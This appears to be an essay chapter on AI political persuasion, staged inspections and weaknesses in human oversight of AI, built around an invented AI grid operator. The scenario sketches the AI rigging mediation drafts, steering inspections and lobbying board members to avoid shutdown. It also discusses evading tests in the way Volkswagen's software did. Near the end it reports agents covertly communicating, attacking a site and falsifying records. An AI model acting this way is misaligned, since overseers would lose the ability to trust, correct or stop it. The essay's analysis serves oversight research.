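The AI in the invented example answers 30,000 complaints one by one, wins over respected critics and makes up a second claimants' group. Researchers have measured how well real systems do similar things. Chatbots change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do when people agree to discuss politics with them, but they have hardly any effect when they slip political arguments into help with everyday tasks.

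### Conversations people agreed to have

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Model size mattered less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the gain from ten times as much computing power at about 1.6 percentage points. A government or company therefore might not need the most advanced model to persuade people.

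The more persuasive models worked by giving people a lot of information quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people chat with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in an election. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the shifts were about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The study measured stated preferences rather than votes, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia,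 2025).

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a human advocate's video in an experiment with 12,988 people. Talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 20 points, while the video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots had an advantage because they typically wrote about 600 words in a conversation, while the video lasted a minute at most.

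*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer contest. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win £1,000.

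| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters who had practised against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote nearly 300 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the best debaters. The number of checkable claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

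The researchers also had the AI compete with professional fundraisers for Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A ruler who relied on such conversations would have to keep repeating them to maintain their effect.

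Changing opinions also differs from getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The methods that changed the most minds weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't support the petition, but it mainly got signatures from people who already did.

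A ruler managing opposition usually wants discontented people to stay at home instead, which these experiments didn't test. The results may be more encouraging for opponents than for the ruler. For example, many members of a claimants' association agree with it but don't turn up, and an AI might get some of them to a march.

### When nobody asked to talk politics

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to measure persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot much like commercial ones and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.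 The other two groups had a normal chatbot, but one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of quiet arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point, possibly chance | 21 points |

The quiet chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage the subject. When it did mention basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject saw more arguments but changed their minds no more than other users did.

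Users of the biased chatbot were slightly more likely than users of the normal one to call it biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably change more minds, but more users would notice the bias, and outsiders could find it by testing the chatbot's answers.

This is the best evidence so far against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change a population's views, but it covers only one issue and a deliberately restrained chatbot. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train it to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. An AI that ran a country's electricity and benefits, like the one in the invented example, wouldn't have to wait for a chance to raise its subjects, because people would write to it about them.

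### Drafting an agreement

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published a test of an AI mediator in *Science*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can make decisions legitimate. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains how it builds a statement for a group:

1. Each member writes an opinion on a question.
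2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. The system predicts how each member would rank the drafts, holds a simulated election among them and shows the group the winner.
4. Members criticize the statement, and the language model revises it.

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants are reported to have preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, since 50% would be a tie, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. But an AI can mediate for far more people at once. According to *Habermolt* (2026), AI mediators can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, and the remaining limit is how much people are willing to read and write. The paper proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to address this.

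The same four steps could settle the dispute over the grid fairly or make it disappear. Suppose that in July, while the board waits for outside inspectors, five people try to agree on advice for the board: two of the retired engineers, the head of the claimants' association and two board members who are satisfied with the system. The system mediates and could offer three drafts.

| Draft | Engineers and claimants' leader (3) | Satisfied board members (2) |
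|---|---|---|
| People run one district's grid by hand this summer | First choice | Third choice |
| The country trains more grid operators | Second choice | First choice |
| Nothing changes | Third choice | Second choice |

An honest mediator includes all three. The summer trial beats each of the others 3–2, and the two board members object that the district might lose power. The mediator adds that the system will stand by to take over, and all five sign.

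A mediator trying to avoid the trial leaves it out, and all five people then prefer training to doing nothing. Everyone signs, but training takes two years, so the advice has no effect on September's vote. The first draft pleases all five people in the managed mediation, compared with only three in the honest one. We therefore can't tell whether a mediator was fair by asking participants how much they like a statement.

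Criticism would probably catch the missing option if the five were in the same room. But *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that participants in the Habermas Machine can't interact directly. Each of the three who wanted a trial might write to the mediator about it and assume that nobody else had. The engineers got as far as they did in May because they talked to each other without going through the system.

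Some critics object even to honest AI mediation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, so a machine built to find agreement may undermine what he valued. This objection seems right where people have a real conflict of interest, but it is less convincing when a group has to make a decision by a deadline.

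### Simulating a crowd

Opponents judge their chances partly by how many others seem to agree with them, as in the example of the invented town of 1,000 adults. Fake supporters of the government could make discontented people think they are alone, and fake radicals could scare moderates away from the opposition.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Science*, 2026) warns that AI agents could work together to infiltrate communities and fabricate agreement. The agents in such a swarm keep consistent identities, share information and adjust to people's reactions with little human direction. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) judges that the components are already emerging but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use.

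The cases companies have caught are mostly less advanced. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations whose operators used its AI, Claude. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenters, published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and took whichever political side the client paid for. A Turkish company built a system for Malaysia with about a thousand fake accounts and voter data for all 222 constituencies. Neither seems to have reached many real people. Operations reached more people when state radio or television carried the material, and a ruler could have arranged that before AI existed.

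Other cases come closer to the Trust, the Soviet secret police's fake resistance movement. Someone cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Another operator ghost-wrote testimony for a session of the United Nations Human Rights Council. Deceptions like these only have to fool a few important people.

Anthropic can see only operations that use its own product, and it often stops them before they are finished. The finding that most of them failed to attract real people may therefore be weak evidence about the ones it missed.

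Anthropic has also tested whether its models could run an influence campaign from start to finish. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's then-latest models refused nearly every task. With safeguards removed, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. Anthropic published these results in April and has released stronger models since.

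### The American midterms of November 2026

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-linked groups produced 90% of the ads, and the Republicans lost badly. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents faked most often on video, won the Texas Senate race. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI.

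The Republicans lost despite a large advantage in AI advertising, so that advantage wasn't enough to overcome the other influences on voters. The ads may still have helped, because the Republicans might have lost by more without them.

Some campaigns tried something closer to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that exchanged texts with thousands of voters a day, using material the campaign had approved. The chatbots recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds. The records may prove as useful as the persuasion. A ruler who tolerates protest to learn about grievances could use such chatbots to get some of the same information, at least from people who felt safe enough to answer.

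Russia took part too, according to American intelligence. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) covers a series of videos in which fake celebrities urged Americans not to vote for Democrats. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that automated accounts inflated the number of views. False stories can also spread through AI systems that people already use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about Talarico.

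Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had consulted chatbots about the election. People asked for facts much more often than for judgements. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude in one week of September included a request for a voting recommendation. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that some chatbots did recommend candidates.

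### Letting AI decide

People who wouldn't ask a chatbot how to vote may still defer to AI on technical questions, which are mostly what an oversight board deals with. The clearest experiments on such deference come from medicine, where researchers can check who was right.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

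Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. This wasn't a randomized experiment, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within months, whereas the people who would have to run an electricity grid by hand might not have practised for years.

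In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the program outperform the human. An AI that wanted people to keep deferring to it would therefore have a reason to hide its errors.

### From a conversation to a country

The main obstacle to steering a whole society is getting people's attention. If 5% of voters had an open conversation that shifted support by 21 points, as in the basic income trial, national support would move by about one point, which can decide a close election. A ten-point shift would require nearly half of all voters to have one. If the effect faded as quickly as it did among British participants, most of the change would probably be gone within a year.

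The experiments also let one persuader argue unopposed. In a real campaign, voters hear from the other side too, and it may have its own AI. Two equally persuasive systems might largely cancel each other out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides have equal access, the companies that build the systems could gain power by deciding which positions their AI will argue for. A ruler who controlled such a company could let every party use the same excellent campaign assistant, as long as it always refused to argue about the reserved matters.

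Growing distrust of AI might protect people, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't so far made them less persuasive. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says distrust of AI is the one thing left and right seem to agree on. That distrust can also be useful to a ruler. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily told Axios that he worries less about people believing fakes than about bad actors dismissing real evidence as fake. If a technician leaked a genuine recording of the grid system's faults, a suspicious public might dismiss it as fake.

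None of this gives a real system the political skill of Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which wins over nearly everyone who matters, but a system can manage opposition without winning over everyone. In the invented example, only nine people can order the system switched off, and four of them already want to. The member who could cast the fifth vote will read the system's messages about the grid every working day until September as part of her job, so the system doesn't have to look for a chance to raise the subject with her. If she is like the people in these experiments, she will have trouble telling which of its claims are false, though she can still phone an engineer to check them.

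## How have inspections been staged, and what made them honest?

People who can't check a ruler's claims themselves can send someone to look, which gives the ruler a reason to control who comes, where they go and what happens to them if they find something. The SS staged an inspection of the Theresienstadt ghetto in 1944, and many governments now invite election observers who approve almost anything. But a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat made dishonest auditors much more truthful by changing who chose and paid them.

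### A day in Theresienstadt

Theresienstadt was a fortress town in the occupied Czech lands where the SS held Jews, many of whom it later deported to be killed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Swiss body that visits prisoners of war, first asked to enter in September 1942. According to *What did he really see?* (Palmieri, 2026), the Nazi authorities put the visit off five times during 22 months of negotiation and finally gave permission four days before it took place.

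The SS used the delay to make prisoners plant gardens, paint houses and rehearse cultural programmes. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the SS also deported 7,503 people to Auschwitz in three days in May 1944, partly to make the ghetto look less crowded. holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* describes officials checking the route several times in advance. On the day of the visit, they ordered prisoners to wear their best clothes and kept war veterans and disabled people off the streets.

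Three delegates came on 23 June. Two were Danes, because the ghetto held Jews from Denmark, and the third was Maurice Rossel, a Swiss doctor who had worked for the ICRC since February. Nazi officials accompanied them throughout. Palmieri writes that Rossel couldn't move around freely and could speak to only one inhabitant, Paul Eppstein, the head of the Jewish council, who gave a welcome speech. The historian Fracapane found that the SS gave some Danish prisoners better housing just before the visit, told them how to behave and threatened to deport them if they revealed the real conditions.

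Rossel reported that conditions were acceptable. He also called Theresienstadt a "final camp", meaning that the SS sent nobody on from there. In fact, the SS had sent those 7,503 people to Auschwitz five weeks before the visit, and it sent more than 18,000 others that autumn. The delegates needed to ask how many people had arrived in total and where the missing ones were. The SS had also kept several thousand earlier deportees together in a "family camp" at Auschwitz, possibly to show to the Red Cross. The historian Miroslav Kárný argued that Rossel's report made a second staged visit unnecessary. The SS murdered most of the family camp's remaining prisoners in July.

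Palmieri, a historian at the ICRC, thinks Rossel realized the visit was staged. Rossel's report repeatedly expresses astonishment and mentions food that people couldn't get even in Prague. Five of his 38 photographs show a fire drill, which Palmieri reads as a hint that the whole visit was a show. Palmieri may be right, but sincere astonishment would look the same on paper, and in 1979 Rossel refused to retract the report. Even if Rossel meant to warn his readers, a warning they had to infer from his tone was not much use to them.

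Palmieri says the ICRC feared losing access to other camps if it refused the visit. It sent a junior delegate partly because the Germans had wanted Carl-Jakob Burckhardt, a famous delegate whose approval would have made better propaganda. Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt* summarizes a September 1944 message showing that the ICRC decided not to publicize Rossel's impressions. It worried that the Germans would use them and that it might upset the Nazis.

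Camp commandants also had time to prepare for ordinary ICRC visits to prisoners of war, since the ICRC announced them in advance. To correct for this, its delegates interviewed prisoners in private, which the ICRC normally insisted on. It visited Theresienstadt without private interviews. The ICRC now also asks to record prisoners' names and make repeat visits. At Theresienstadt, comparing name lists from April and June would have revealed the May deportations regardless of how the camp looked.

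### Observers who approve almost anything

Since the 1990s most governments outside the established democracies have invited foreign observers to their elections, because refusing looks like an admission of fraud. In the early 2000s, after observers' criticism helped set off revolutions in Georgia and Ukraine, some governments began inviting friendlier observers as well. *Zombies Ahead* (Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) calls these groups "zombie" monitors and defines them as neither willing nor able to report fraud. Such a group may send a few people on election day only, visit hardly any polling stations, and praise the vote before the polls have closed.

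Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) concluded in a 42-page report that Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election had no genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, called the same election "competitive, open, free" in a ten-page report.

Nobody had a full list of low-quality election monitors, so Sunn Bush and colleagues looked for every foreign monitor at 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020. They found 141 organizations and tried two tests of quality. An organization failed the first if it hadn't signed a 2005 declaration of principles for election observers, and 107 hadn't. It failed the second if it mostly published no final report or one under three pages long, which was true of 113. Reports from high-quality groups averaged 43 pages.

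Under the first test, low-quality monitors observed about 23% of elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. By then they were observing about as many elections as high-quality monitors.

The first test is crude. The list in *Supporting Information for “Zombies Ahead”* (2024) includes the United Nations human rights office and the United States Institute of Peace, which hardly belong with groups that exist to approve rigged votes, and some groups that did sign rarely criticize anyone. So the percentages are better evidence of a trend than of how many elections had a truly compliant observer.

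Partial democracies were more likely to host these monitors than the harshest autocracies were, and Botswana, a democracy, often hosted them. Ties to Russia, the main sponsor of such groups, predicted their presence more consistently than a country's level of democracy did. A country that exported nothing to Russia had a 42% chance of hosting at least one group, compared with 60% for a country that sent a quarter of its exports there. Some governments may therefore invite them to please an ally or a regional organization, without intending to deceive their own voters.

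### Do they fool anyone?

Maria Debre and Lee Morgenbesser argue in *Out of the Shadows* (2017) that autocrats use sympathetic election-monitoring groups to persuade citizens that an election was honest and the ruler has a right to govern. The groups have official-sounding names, recruit former politicians and copy one another's language. Before Cambodia's 2018 election, the government kept the main opposition party off the ballot, and the European Union refused to send a mission. The government instead brought in politicians from European populist parties and presented them to the press as "EU observers".

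*Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) examines unrest after elections in countries that weren't liberal democracies. When two monitors both condemned an election, its model predicts about 12 protests, clashes or similar events in the following month. When one condemned it and the other approved it, the model predicts about two. The comparison rests on at most about 30 cases of disagreement. A government with enough friends to arrange a favourable verdict may also be better at preventing protest, although the difference remained when Morrison and colleagues controlled for censorship and repression.

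They also ran an experiment with 583 people in Turkey, mostly opposition supporters. Those who read that two monitors disagreed about an imaginary election thought the election was fairer, and were less willing to support protests, than those who read that both monitors had condemned it. But the approving monitor was sometimes the OSCE, which has a good reputation, so the experiment tests the effect of disagreement in general. A zombie monitor's approval might count for less.

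In *Blaming the Refs*, Özkaraca and Pratt (2026) tested the effect of approval from a "zombie", or low-quality, election monitor. They asked roughly 1,000 Kenyans to rate the credibility of an imaginary election from 0 to 10. Criticism from the European Union or African Union lowered the average rating by about two points, from 5.1. Adding that the East African Community, a zombie monitor, had approved the election made strong supporters of the winner find it more credible and opponents find it less credible, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out.

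The same approval may have worked better on foreigners. Özkaraca and Pratt put 205 current and former American officials through a simulated White House meeting about the election. Criticism cut their confidence in it by 25 points out of 100, and the friendly verdict seems to have restored about a third of that. Chance alone could produce a result that large about one time in eleven. If the effect is real, officials who decide whether to suspend aid are easier to confuse than voters.

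A friendly monitor can help a ruler without persuading many people. In the example town of 1,000 adults, ten extra marchers turned a crowd of 50 into one of 660. A second verdict that made those ten unsure would have kept the crowd small.

Observers can also do some good. Susan Hyde studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election in *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (2007). The OSCE had assigned its observers to polling stations almost at random. In the first round, the president's share of the vote was about six points lower at the stations they visited, presumably because officials cheated less when foreigners were watching.

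### Gujarat changes who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help, and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one, the old system continued. In the other, they made four changes:

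1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover an honest audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke, when 59% did. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit, as if they had started from the limit and worked backwards. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once and told the truth more often under the new ones, so they had been able to measure smoke correctly all along.

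The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, a plant in the middle would have moved to a level cleaner than about 58% of the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of being fined or closed by the regulator.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might have failed if auditors had still expected nobody to check them.

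### What did the inspected party control?

| | Choice of inspector | What the inspector saw | What the inspector stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theresienstadt | The Germans asked for a famous delegate, but the ICRC sent Rossel | The SS set the date, the route and the conversations | The ICRC's access to other camps |
| Friendly election monitors | The government invites them | Often a few polling stations on one day | Future invitations and political ties |
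| Gujarat, old system | The factory hired the auditor | The auditor could measure freely, but had little reason to | The factory's business |
| Gujarat, new system | A lottery | The same, but engineers might check the figures | Pay, if the figures were wrong |

The ICRC chose whom it sent, but this did little good because the SS controlled everything else. The German Red Cross, a much less independent body, may have reported more accurately on its earlier visit to Theresienstadt in June 1943, before most of the preparations. Palmieri says it thought conditions acceptable, but other accounts say it reported overcrowding and hunger.

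More inspections don't necessarily help either. In another experiment, run alongside the audit trial, the same four economists doubled the rate at which Gujarat's regulator inspected a random group of plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Those plants obeyed the rules only slightly more, partly because the regulator had already been targeting the worst offenders.

### Could the same rules work on something cleverer than a factory?

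The finding about payment probably applies well beyond smokestack inspections. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings, while its rival Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012) that in those years Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. The gap disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging companies too.

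In the Gujarat trial, however, a regulator could impose the new rules on factories. No authority could impose them on the SS, and none can randomly assign observers to a sovereign country's election. The reform would also change nothing if an AI already controlled the body that ran the lottery and the central fund.

The trial also fixed a problem of motive. The auditors knew how to find the truth, but the factories hid it by influencing them. An inspected party can also deceive an inspector who is honest and well paid. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test from clues such as a steering wheel that didn't turn. The cars ran cleanly during the test but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving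 them on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers had to guess what a test would look like, and their software couldn't adapt to a new one. A capable AI might recognize an unfamiliar test as it happened. In Gujarat, the second set of engineers helped because they had their own instruments and the factory had no influence over them. An AI might supply the equipment used to repeat the measurements, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027* with its fake inspection tool.

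Choosing inspection sites at random still limits even a clever AI, because it can't prepare everything. Random choice works best for checking physical things that take time to change. Between the inspectors' choice of a building and their arrival, an AI could rewrite a computer log, but it would find it much harder to repair a machine or fill an empty warehouse.

### Thirty substations and one afternoon

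In the invented example, the board has asked the system that runs the grid to arrange the inspectors' visit. The retired engineers say that handing the grid back to people would mean three days of power cuts, and the system says two weeks. The length of the cuts depends largely on whether the hand-operated switches in the country's 200 substations still work, and they do in 180.

In August the system proposes an engineering firm that has an excellent reputation and also hopes to win a maintenance contract from it. The system suggests visiting six substations, all among the 20 with rusted switches, and offers to book the hotels. The inspectors would test the switches carefully and honestly report that none worked.

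The board member with the deciding vote phones one of the engineers, who tells her to change the arrangements. The board's clerk picks another firm by drawing names from a hat and pays it from the board's own budget. Each morning the inspectors roll dice to choose which substations to visit. With six substations chosen at random, the chance of finding only rusted switches would be less than one in a million. The inspectors visit 30 and find that 27 switches work. A different firm then rechecks five of the 30 and gets the same results.

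The inspectors still have to estimate, from which switches work, how many days of power cuts to expect. That depends on how the power stations respond when people give the orders, which nobody has tried for years. The inspectors therefore ask to run one district by hand for an afternoon. They have to tell the system about the test because it will be running the surrounding districts.

After forty minutes the lights go out. The system's records show a failed transformer in the next district, and the inspectors confirm this. The transformer was old and might have failed that afternoon anyway. They report that the switches support the engineers' estimate and that they can't explain the power cut. The board gets their report a week before it votes.

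## Could today's oversight of AI be staged?

Auditors in Gujarat told the truth once factories stopped choosing and paying them. By contrast, in late 2026 AI companies mostly still choose who examines their systems, how long the examiners stay and what they may publish. Officials who approve an AI's decisions often know little about a case beyond what the AI has told them. Governments can force companies to hand over documents, but they have only begun to do so. Most of these weaknesses come from choices by companies and lawmakers. Some evidence also suggests that AI systems learn to please whoever scores them.

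### People who approve an AI's decisions

Many laws let a government use an algorithm as long as a person has the final say. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions. Others require that officials be free to overrule the computer, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

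Green argues that people can't do what these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold it the software can both blame the official who signed off. Before adopting an algorithm, he would require agencies to show that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The public would then have to approve the plan.

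American policymakers still rely heavily on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds this reliance in the White House's national policy framework for AI and in new state legislation.

Experiments since Green's survey mostly support his doubts. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as one programmed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

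In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants. Participants with no AI or an unbiased one chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms behaved similarly.

These were simulations, and people might take more care over a real applicant. They might also take less because, according to Green, overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

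Suppose an agency's AI decides 10,000 benefit claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Ten people, each working eight hours a day, share the job of approving every decision. They have about 29 seconds per claim and catch one error in ten. After 20 working days they have found 200 errors in 200,000 decisions, so the AI looks 99.9% accurate. If they instead spent 20 minutes on each of 240 randomly chosen claims a day and caught every error in them, they would find only about 48 errors over the same period. But those errors would be among 4,800 claims, so the agency would learn that the true error rate was about 1%. Under the first arrangement, a person approves every decision but nine-tenths of the errors go unnoticed, even though nobody intended to hide them.

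Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it with a button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Another article requires whoever uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

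An AI that ran an electricity grid and decided benefit claims, like the one in the invented country, would probably count as high-risk on both grounds. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum number of errors that overseers have to catch. A company could supply the button, a manual and a training course without anyone finding out whether the overseers notice mistakes. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months for uses like these.

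### Who lets the evaluators in?

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks from a test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

OpenAI investigated and, according to its technical report, hired outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also gave access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In August, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

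| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Choice of investigators | OpenAI invited them |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI, in three visits |
| Scope | Dates that OpenAI set, and seven questions that both sides agreed |
| Access | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
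| Publication | OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public, except the general terms of the work |

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. It left out the unauthorized message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also left out the questions that matter most in deciding whether OpenAI should carry on: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

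Within these limits, the investigators asked for more complete evidence and got it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which its staff had found by searching for signs of a break-in. After the investigators complained that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 records of agents that had used the main message board. To check this larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the board's traffic.

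They couldn't question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using it too. They also couldn't search OpenAI's computers themselves, so even their random check relied on OpenAI's copy of the message board.

In their private report to OpenAI, the investigators quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state on the first page that, except where the text indicates otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that METR, which took no fee, depends on good relationships with companies for access. They worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

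Many records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. As a reader, the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They estimate that over 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

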